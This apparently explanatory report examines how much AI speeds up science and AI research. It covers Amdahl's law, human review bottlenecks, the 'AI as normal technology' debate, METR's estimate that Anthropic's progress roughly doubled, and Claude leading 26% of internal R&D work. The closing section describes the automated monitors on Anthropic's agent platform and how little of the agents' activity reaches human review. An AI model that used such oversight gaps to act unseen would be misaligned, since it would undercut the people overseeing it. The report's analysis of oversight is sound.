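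Evidence on how many AI systems people can manage comes mostly from offices. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers in which self-reported productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell sharply with four or more. Work that required close oversight of AI took 14% more mental effort. The survey counted tools rather than projects, and it cannot show that the extra tools caused the decline. Drawing on experience, Osmani advises programmers in *The Orchestration Tax is You* to run only as many agents as they can properly review.

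### Does the human share stay fixed?

Amdahl's law is exact, but it applies to a fixed human share of the work, h. If h kept falling, the maximum speedup would keep rising, and human-directed AI would no longer provide only a one-time gain.

Some evidence suggests that the share of work humans must direct is falling. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, in which people once made every decision (Campbell, 2026). Within Anthropic, people intervened an average of 5.4 times per session with its programming agent in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

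The share also depends on who is directing. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 programming sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the AI, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and five times as much written output. A scientist who knows what to ask for could therefore direct more work in the same hours. AI can also reduce the demand on people by looking things up. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) models agents that share one person's attention and can search for missing information instead of waiting for an answer, though searching takes time they could have spent on the task.

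Liang agrees that the novelty fraction shrinks as AI learns what people want and new work becomes routine. Liang expects the decline to be gradual, as with writing and calculus, but cannot rule out a sudden drop.

People can also make up for a scarce step by doing more of the others, though Amdahl's law assumes they can't. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, supposes that coding used to take half of their time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Using a standard economic formula that lets extra code partly stand in for other work, Kwa calculates that each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done, compared with a maximum of 2 under Amdahl's law.

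This evidence is only suggestive. AI may write longer code for the same job, and if it uses about 1.8 times as many lines, one version of Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code that adds little to research, partly because coding has become fun. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

The human share can rise as well, because AI output needs checking. According to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. Peer reviewers' time is also scarce. Invitations to review papers in a major submission system more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, but the share that scientists accepted fell from 43% to 22%, so the number of reviews they agreed to do stayed roughly level or grew only a little. Most of this cannot be due to AI, since the trend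 began years before researchers had useful chatbots, but AI that helps people write more papers will increase the demand for reviews.

### Letting AI advise while a person decides

Even if scientists make the final decisions, AI could help by proposing the next experiment, giving its reasons and listing the alternatives.

Anthropic tested Claude's advice on next research steps using records of its own researchers at work. At 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, Claude was shown only what had happened up to then and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the April 2026 model. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred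 the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The AI therefore gave useful advice to researchers who were stuck, but it was a poor replacement for the others, who would have given up many good decisions by always following it. Researchers still have to recognize which situation they are in, and this takes time and expertise.

Good advice would raise the speedup in two ways, and Amdahl's law covers only the first, which is saving human time. If advice cuts the human share of the work from 10% to 5%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 20 times. Advice can also improve the choices people make without saving any time. If half of a laboratory's projects used to lead nowhere and advice reduced that to a quarter, the laboratory would get 1.5 times as many useful results from the same hours.

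Choosing directions is only part of what people contribute. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-assisted discovery, divides the human contribution into guiding the AI's search, checking what it finds and adding one's own ideas. AI could take over some of the checking. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of quality, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, although it raised more incorrect points. Two AI reviewers also shared 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person, and a mistake that one AI reviewer misses is more likely to be missed by the others.

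### Approving more than people can check

Scientists can direct more projects by checking each one less. A scientist with time to supervise 20 projects can approve 40, which doubles the apparent speedup. Whether science moves faster depends on how many of the results are sound.

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), proper review is possible only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one does not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, reviewers have to skip some outputs or rush them all. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

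Suppose a scientist directing 20 projects catches most errors, and 80% of the published results are sound, so 16 are sound and 4 are wrong. With 40 projects, each gets half the attention. If only 40% of the results are then sound, the scientist still publishes 16 sound results, along with 24 wrong ones that other researchers may build on. A smaller fall in quality would still leave a gain in sound results. Nobody has good figures for how much quality would fall in science.

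*Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who glance at each AI draft and check it closely only if it looks risky enough. As the queue grows, they require stronger warning signs before they look closely, so more drafts get through without a full check. This is sensible if errors are easy to spot at a glance, but AI can produce errors that look plausible.

Users described similar habits in interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They checked less when the stakes seemed low, they were short of time or they trusted the AI. Sometimes they did this deliberately and sometimes without noticing. One participant started checking properly again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A nominally human-directed project could therefore become autonomous without anybody deciding that it should.

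Telling people to be more careful probably won't solve this. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), people accept fewer wrong answers when checking takes less effort or when they can see the consequences of a mistake. Software companies have gone furthest in making checking easier, because a computer can run tests on every change. Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck, calculated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

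In Liang's model, automatic tests and formal proofs can reduce the effort of checking to almost nothing, but they do not reduce the effort of deciding what to test or prove. Frontier research that no computer can check is the hardest case because people must both specify the work and judge the results.

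## Why do some researchers expect slow change even with very capable AI?

By Amdahl's law, the steps that people must still do limit how much a research project can speed up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that some of the tightest limits lie outside the project, in everything that must happen before an advance changes people's lives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (April 2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades.

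They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology that is normal in their sense can still have enormous effects. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, not as something like a separate species that acts on its own. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of most jobs.

Their forecast therefore assumes less autonomy than Amodei's, but the case for slow change doesn't depend on that assumption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to AI systems, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. If they are right, a data center full of autonomous AI researchers would face the same limits as a person with a good chatbot.

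### Limits at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor follow a technology from its invention to its effects on society. Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this path into four stages and list what slows each one.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding |
| Innovation, meaning products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last mile; reliability |
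| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

More autonomy would loosen some of these limits and tighten others.

Herding means that researchers crowd into whatever approach is currently working and neglect the alternatives. Autonomous AI researchers could loosen this limit, because a company could assign a few thousand of them to explore unfashionable ideas without risking anyone's career. But copies of one model may share the same preferences, and if a million of them favored the same idea, they would crowd into it in larger numbers than human researchers do now.

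The "last mile" is the work of turning an impressive model into a product people can depend on. A model may be able to do a task, but not reliably, and autonomy makes this worse. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and takes 100 steps without a check, it finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time. If a person checks after every ten steps, a mistake wastes at most ten steps. An AI that catches its own errors would do better, but the longer it works alone, the more reliable it has to be.

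Products also improve through use. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because they had to drive on real roads and fail there. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes two resulting delays. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to use a system while its bugs are being fixed. An autonomous system could collect more data by itself, but only if people let it act before it has proved reliable. These delays hardly apply to AI research, where most failures happen inside a computer and hurt nobody.

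### Is slow adoption just an excuse?

By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as evidence that people adopt technology slowly, even when anyone can open it in a browser. The figures are now more than two years old and use has grown, but trying a tool is still different from reorganizing one's work around it.

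The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged this kind of explanation in an early 2026 interview with Amodei, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel called diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, "cope" that people reach for when a model can't do a job. He argued that AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it can read all of the company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and an employer who has vetted one copy can hire a thousand more. Yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, which Patel takes as a sign that the models still lack something.

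Amodei argues that even very capable AI takes time to spread through the economy. Large companies adopt Anthropic's programming agent many months later than startups do, although it is just as easy to install. Lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to explain to the managers below them why it is worth $50 million. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Even after AI amounts to a country of geniuses, he thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to arrive, or even five, though he is skeptical of so long a delay.

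Patel's argument applies best to autonomous AI. People have to learn how to use a tool, but a system that reads the files and works out the job for itself would shorten that learning curve. Autonomy would probably also make AI harder to approve. The delays that Amodei describes come from needing people's permission, and people have more reason to hesitate over a system that will act by itself.

Very capable AI would do least to speed up adaptation, the last stage, in which organizations change to make use of a technology. Factory owners had to reorganize their factories before they benefited from electricity. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because radiologists are better than AI at any particular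 skill. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives a more extreme example in air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though it is obviously outdated and costly. New organizations can avoid some of these delays by building themselves around AI from the start, but they still have to follow the same laws.

AI companies are unusual because they are the first users of the technology they invent, so AI could speed up AI research long before it reaches most hospitals or laboratories. For science as a whole, how much slow adoption matters depends on how progress is measured. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by productivity, which rises only when people use an invention, so slow adoption is a direct objection to their forecast of a century of progress in a decade. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of a century's worth of proofs and discoveries.

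### Why new drugs take so long

Both sides usually use medicine as their example. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends in computing power and benchmark scores to 2030. It forecasts much more software, mathematics and early-stage molecular biology by then, but Epoch AI thinks AI's contributions are unlikely to lead to approved medicines by that date under current rules. Clinical trials take so long that the drugs that regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development.

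This argument does not depend on AI being weak. The same report cited autonomously proving a substantive new theorem as a task on which larger models had not yet shown much improvement. AI proofs released in October 2026 have made that example out of date, but the drugs are still in the same trials.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, illustrates how long approval can take. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), it is the first drug from generative AI to enter a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The first patient received a dose on September 9. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would be between late 2029 and late 2030. Approval on that schedule could prove Epoch AI slightly too pessimistic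 about AI drugs reaching the market, but Rentosertib was already in development.

A more autonomous AI would not bring that date forward by much. Doctors would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether their lungs get worse. The AI could supply many more candidates like rentosertib, but each would need its own patients and clinics, and companies would have to choose which ones to put through trials. Only drugs with large effects would get through trials faster, as Amodei argues.

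Treatments also take time to reach patients after approval. In the interview with Patel, Amodei pointed out that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio from the most remote places more than 50 years after the vaccine. He called polio the most difficult case and expects most advances to spread more easily. But he is uncertain enough about the time between the first powerful AI and the last cured patient that it affects how many data centers Anthropic buys.

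Trials need not stay as they are, though. Epoch AI expects that a backlog of promising discoveries would bring strong incentives and more resources to get through the slow steps, perhaps with AI's help. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize people on their own side who think pointing to clinical trials settles the argument. They want researchers to ask next what prevents companies from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures.

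AI could do much of that work as a human-directed tool, for example by building the simulations or finding trial steps that add delay without improving safety. Regulators could check a simulation against finished trials, but they would probably also want to see it predict the results of new ones, and checking those predictions would take as long as the trials themselves. Faster testing therefore seems more likely to help drugs discovered in the 2030s than those in trials now.

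### More papers without more progress

Trials slow the use of discoveries, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could also slow discovery itself. The number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any available measure, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

Nobody can measure scientific progress directly, so researchers who expect slow change use several indirect signs. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite vastly more money and people. Another group counted "disruptive" papers, which are papers that later work cites without also citing the studies those papers built on. The number of disruptive papers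 stayed roughly constant as the total number of papers grew. In 1970, 90% of the papers behind that year's Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, and by 2015 only 50% were.

Each sign has a weakness. Citation habits change, and the disruption measure does not count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. Nobel committees may be taking longer to recognize great work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these problems and conclude that progress has clearly fallen relative to the resources invested, but that the trend in total progress is less certain.

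Only that narrower conclusion matters for the forecasts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept it. They use the same work by Bloom and colleagues, but blame the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which they think enough extra effort can overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is the main cause. Physicists in the 1890s thought their field was nearly complete, just before a major upheaval, and new fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up easy questions.

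Researchers who expect slow change suspect that science is slowing partly because it produces more papers than scientists can read. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists who each read 200 papers a year. If the field publishes 2,000 papers a year, the average paper gets 100 readers. If it publishes 20,000, the average falls to 10, and readers short of time turn to work that is already famous. Strange new ideas then have little chance of catching on, so ambitious researchers avoid pursuing them. Universities make this worse by judging people on how much they publish. The physicist Peter Higgs said he would not have been productive enough to get a modern academic job.

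The ideas equation uses λ to allow for duplicated work. If extra output does harm past some point, λ would be negative beyond that point, and multiplying research effort by ten million would drastically slow progress. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Chu and Evans found that large numbers of new papers keep attention on the papers that are already most cited, but large fields may differ from small ones in other ways, such as age. The historical record shows only that production and progress diverged, not that production held back progress.

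Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could slow science even if overproduction is not to blame. Most scientific uses of AI involve software, and scientists are poor software engineers. A 2016 study found that a fifth of genetics papers contained errors caused by Excel, which turned gene names into dates. In 1,800 biomedical papers, researchers promised to share their data and code, but for 93% of the papers they did not. Errors in the use of machine learning have already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Other scientists may spend years building on these results.

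Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict the planets' positions very well by adding small extra circles, called epicycles, to each path. The Sun-centered model's predictions were no better at first, but it replaced the older model because it was far simpler. An AI trained only to predict might have kept adding epicycles.

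Narayanan and Kapoor compare current policy to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They want journals, universities and funders to reward people for finding errors and bringing results together as well as for publishing. They also want scientists to adopt ordinary engineering practices such as automated tests. AI could help by checking papers for mistakes or rerunning their analyses, neither of which would require much autonomy.

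The effect of autonomy on the shortage of human attention is harder to judge. Human-directed tools that help every scientist write more would make the shortage worse. Autonomous AI researchers could read all 20,000 papers and notice an unusual idea in one that nobody else had opened, but they would also produce far more papers than people can read. That matters little if AI researchers can use each other's results and those results are right. If people have to understand a result before they trust it or build a treatment on it, human attention remains the limit.

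### Could AI remove the limits itself?

Critics mostly attack the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor could be completely right about diffusion and still be wrong to call AI normal, because slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is a poor guide to the next 50 years. It also argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, are better comparisons than personal computers, which were expensive. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

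The strongest point in these replies for forecasts of science is that AI can do some of the thinking that adaptation requires. Unlike electricity, which could not help a factory owner plan a better factory, a capable AI could design a faster trial, draft the rule that permits it and train the staff to run it. Whether that helps depends on why an institution is slow. Simulated drug testing is short of good methods, which AI could supply. Air traffic control has had better options for decades but lacks the money and agreement to adopt them.

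The two sides also disagree about how much room there is above human ability. Narayanan's slides distinguish chess, where people are limited by how fast they can calculate, from medical research, where they are limited by what nobody yet knows, so even a faster thinker would have to wait for data. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with the example of AlphaFold, which raised the accuracy of protein structure prediction from about 40% to about 90% in a field where human speed was not the problem. AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can see patterns people miss, but it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, so it fits Narayanan's view that progress depends on data as well as the critics' view that AI can exceed human ability.

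### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Interest in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which they found strange. They explain in their guide to the essay that they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This is consistent, but it means that AI's test scores can hardly count against them. Evidence about how AI is used could, such as a sharp fall in the time between a discovery and its first use in a patient.

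Their position on AI that improves itself has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that they rarely discussed self-improvement because it would not lead to superintelligence, since better technical design could not remove the external bottlenecks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a major machine learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but the fastest forecasts depend on self-improvement, which his exception covers.

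On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of AI proofs, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Five weeks later, Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they still expect people and organizations to set the pace of change. One of the group's four research directions is measuring progress toward AI that automates AI research.

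They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. The October results fit their account because a proof that a computer can check is easy to verify, however hard it was to find. As evidence that AI does worse on open-ended tasks, they cite an experiment in which they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

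## How much faster is AI research going with humans still in charge?

Outsiders have measured the speedup in AI research more closely than in any other science, but other sciences would probably gain less from the same AI. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, so an agent can do it without a laboratory, and a small experiment may give an answer within hours. The people who build the AI are also its first users, and they can change it when it hinders their work.

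One of Anthropic's internal tests illustrates the value of quick feedback. The company asks each new version of Claude to make training code run faster, and a program can time the code after every change. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The pace of Anthropic's overall progress has only about doubled.

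### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That factor comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

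METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, METR offers two possible explanations. If Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, some of its later gains were catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. If the rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, the old scores overstated those models' ability, and 1.4 is too low. METR settled on about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

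These numbers describe progress on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work. For example, models could improve twice as fast as before at fixing programs that come with tests, but no faster at choosing research topics.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On the 1.9 estimate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the speedup of 1.7 from AI alone that the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts.

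METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the rest of METR's reasoning, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access would have had to make a judgment.

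The pace of progress can also double without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly the same time, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were on the rise, and companies were making more use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. METR's comparison period also starts around then, so Anthropic's recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one. But a new training method could have caused part of the recent doubling, as may have happened in 2024.

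It is also uncertain whether the faster pace will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks this rules out the single jump. According to Globaia, the newsletter Scheme disagrees, arguing that one jump fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next, and that the real speedup could be 1.2 to 1.5 if the jump came from one bigger training run.

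Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, although its public wording was more cautious. In August 2026 it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

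The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why twice the progress takes far more than twice the work

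Doubling what a company's researchers get done does not by itself double its progress, because researchers are only one input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve partly through more computing power for training and partly through better algorithms. If computing power for training grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, to double the overall pace of improvement. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

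Researchers also need computing power to test their algorithms. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as much labor is needed, but warns that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

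Cotra compares the tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since a team wastes effort on coordination. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff give a figure of about twelvefold.

Tadepalli thinks this credits AI with too much, because Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research:

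software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to rise 5.3-fold without extra computing power for experiments. If Anthropic also doubled that computing power relative to its previous trend, a threefold rise in labor would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% when the extra computing power is counted separately, and says this doesn't depend on the exact formula. With METR's estimate of 1.9, AI alone would then account for a speedup of less than about 1.5.

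The disagreement is partly about which gains to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI made its researchers so productive, AI indirectly caused the gain from that computing power. But such gains require money and chips, and a company cannot keep doubling those as easily as it can copy an agent.

### Staff estimates and METR's trials

Estimates of how much faster researchers work rely heavily on self-reports. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, according to the news site gentic.news. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

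In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains what a fourfold productivity gain would mean. Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the multiplier was about 1.55.

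Greenblatt's formula turns each of these estimates into a pace of progress. If algorithms account for between half and two thirds of AI progress, which is what Cotra's figures imply, and nothing else changes, the results are:

| Estimated gain in research labor | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt, spring 2026) | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
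| 4 times (median of Anthropic's staff, March 2026) | 2.1 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| 12 times (informal staff reports, autumn 2026) | 3.9 | 2.5 to 2.9 |

METR's figure of about 1.7 from AI alone is close to what a fourfold gain in labor would produce, and well below what the twelvefold gain that staff report would imply. Either staff are overestimating, or ideas have been getting harder to find as quickly as Cotra supposes. A pace measured over a whole year would also be lower than one based on what staff say about their latest tools.

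METR tested such self-reports in a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't measure how much today's agents help. It still shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up. METR started a larger follow-up, which had around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by the time of METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and left them out, so the follow-up probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. In early 2026 METR thought that developers were getting more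 from AI than a year earlier, but that this design could no longer measure how much.

METR (2026) had the same doubts about the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, which it reviewed in May. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The November assessment avoids part of this problem because its main figure comes from benchmark scores.

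### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents of July 2026, then sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

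In August 2026, Claude "led" (level 4) 26% of the work. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at level 5. A year earlier, most of the work had been at level 2 ("assists").

The share that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August.

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of Claude with ratings by its staff. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. When two members of staff rated the same task, they agreed exactly only 35% of the time. This suggests that Claude is a reasonable judge and that the scale is imprecise. Agreement within one level does little to support the 26% figure, because "collaborates" and "leads" are one level apart. The rise since March is more reliable than the figure for any single month, provided that Claude judged each month the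 same way.

The index also gives little information about how important the tasks are. According to Globaia's summary of the task ratings published with Epoch AI's scale, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and dividing up computing power are only a few of the 62 tasks, but they determine the purpose of the others. All are rated level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide.

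### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

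Google DeepMind's result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures. Google DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic rated kinds of task, so the other 12% of code changes could go through without a person even if no kind of task is fully automatic. Each company also chose its own index, and no outsider has examined Google DeepMind as METR examined Anthropic. But AI writes most of the code at both companies and only one of them reports a faster pace, so the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

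If Google DeepMind is right about itself, METR's 1.4 estimate for all developers looks more plausible, and part of Anthropic's doubling may be catching up after all. Google DeepMind could also be some months behind Anthropic in putting agents to work.

Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve new models, though the phrase often means AI that builds its successors by itself. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own and that he said people would keep oversight of it.

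Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and Kavukcuoglu cited self-improvement as one reason they came so quickly. A company can release models more often without improving them faster, for example by offering several sizes of the same system. The interview included no measurement to replace the October one, so it is weak evidence that the lab's pace had changed within seven weeks.

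### A doubling without full autonomy

The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while people were still in charge. METR found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Human-directed AI can therefore measurably speed up a whole field, at least one where the work is digital.

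AI's contribution to the speedup grew over the same months in which Claude began to lead work, which suggests that more autonomy helped. The pace picked up in October 2025, when Claude led almost none of the work, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role at that stage. By October 2026, METR put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%, and Claude's share of leading roles had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

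This does not prove that letting Claude lead caused the gain. Each new model was also a better tool, so it would have written better code and found more bugs even if researchers had kept it at level 3. Anthropic could separate the effect of autonomy from that of a better model by giving several teams the newest model, letting it run whole tasks for some and having the others approve every step. No company has published such an experiment.

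Humans in charge of AI research also now oversee it less closely. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over a thousand per agent per day. An automatic monitor checked each action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 conversations a week, of which around 50 went to a person. These monitors screen for harmful behavior, and staff also review research results in the ordinary way, but people do not see most of what the agents decide.

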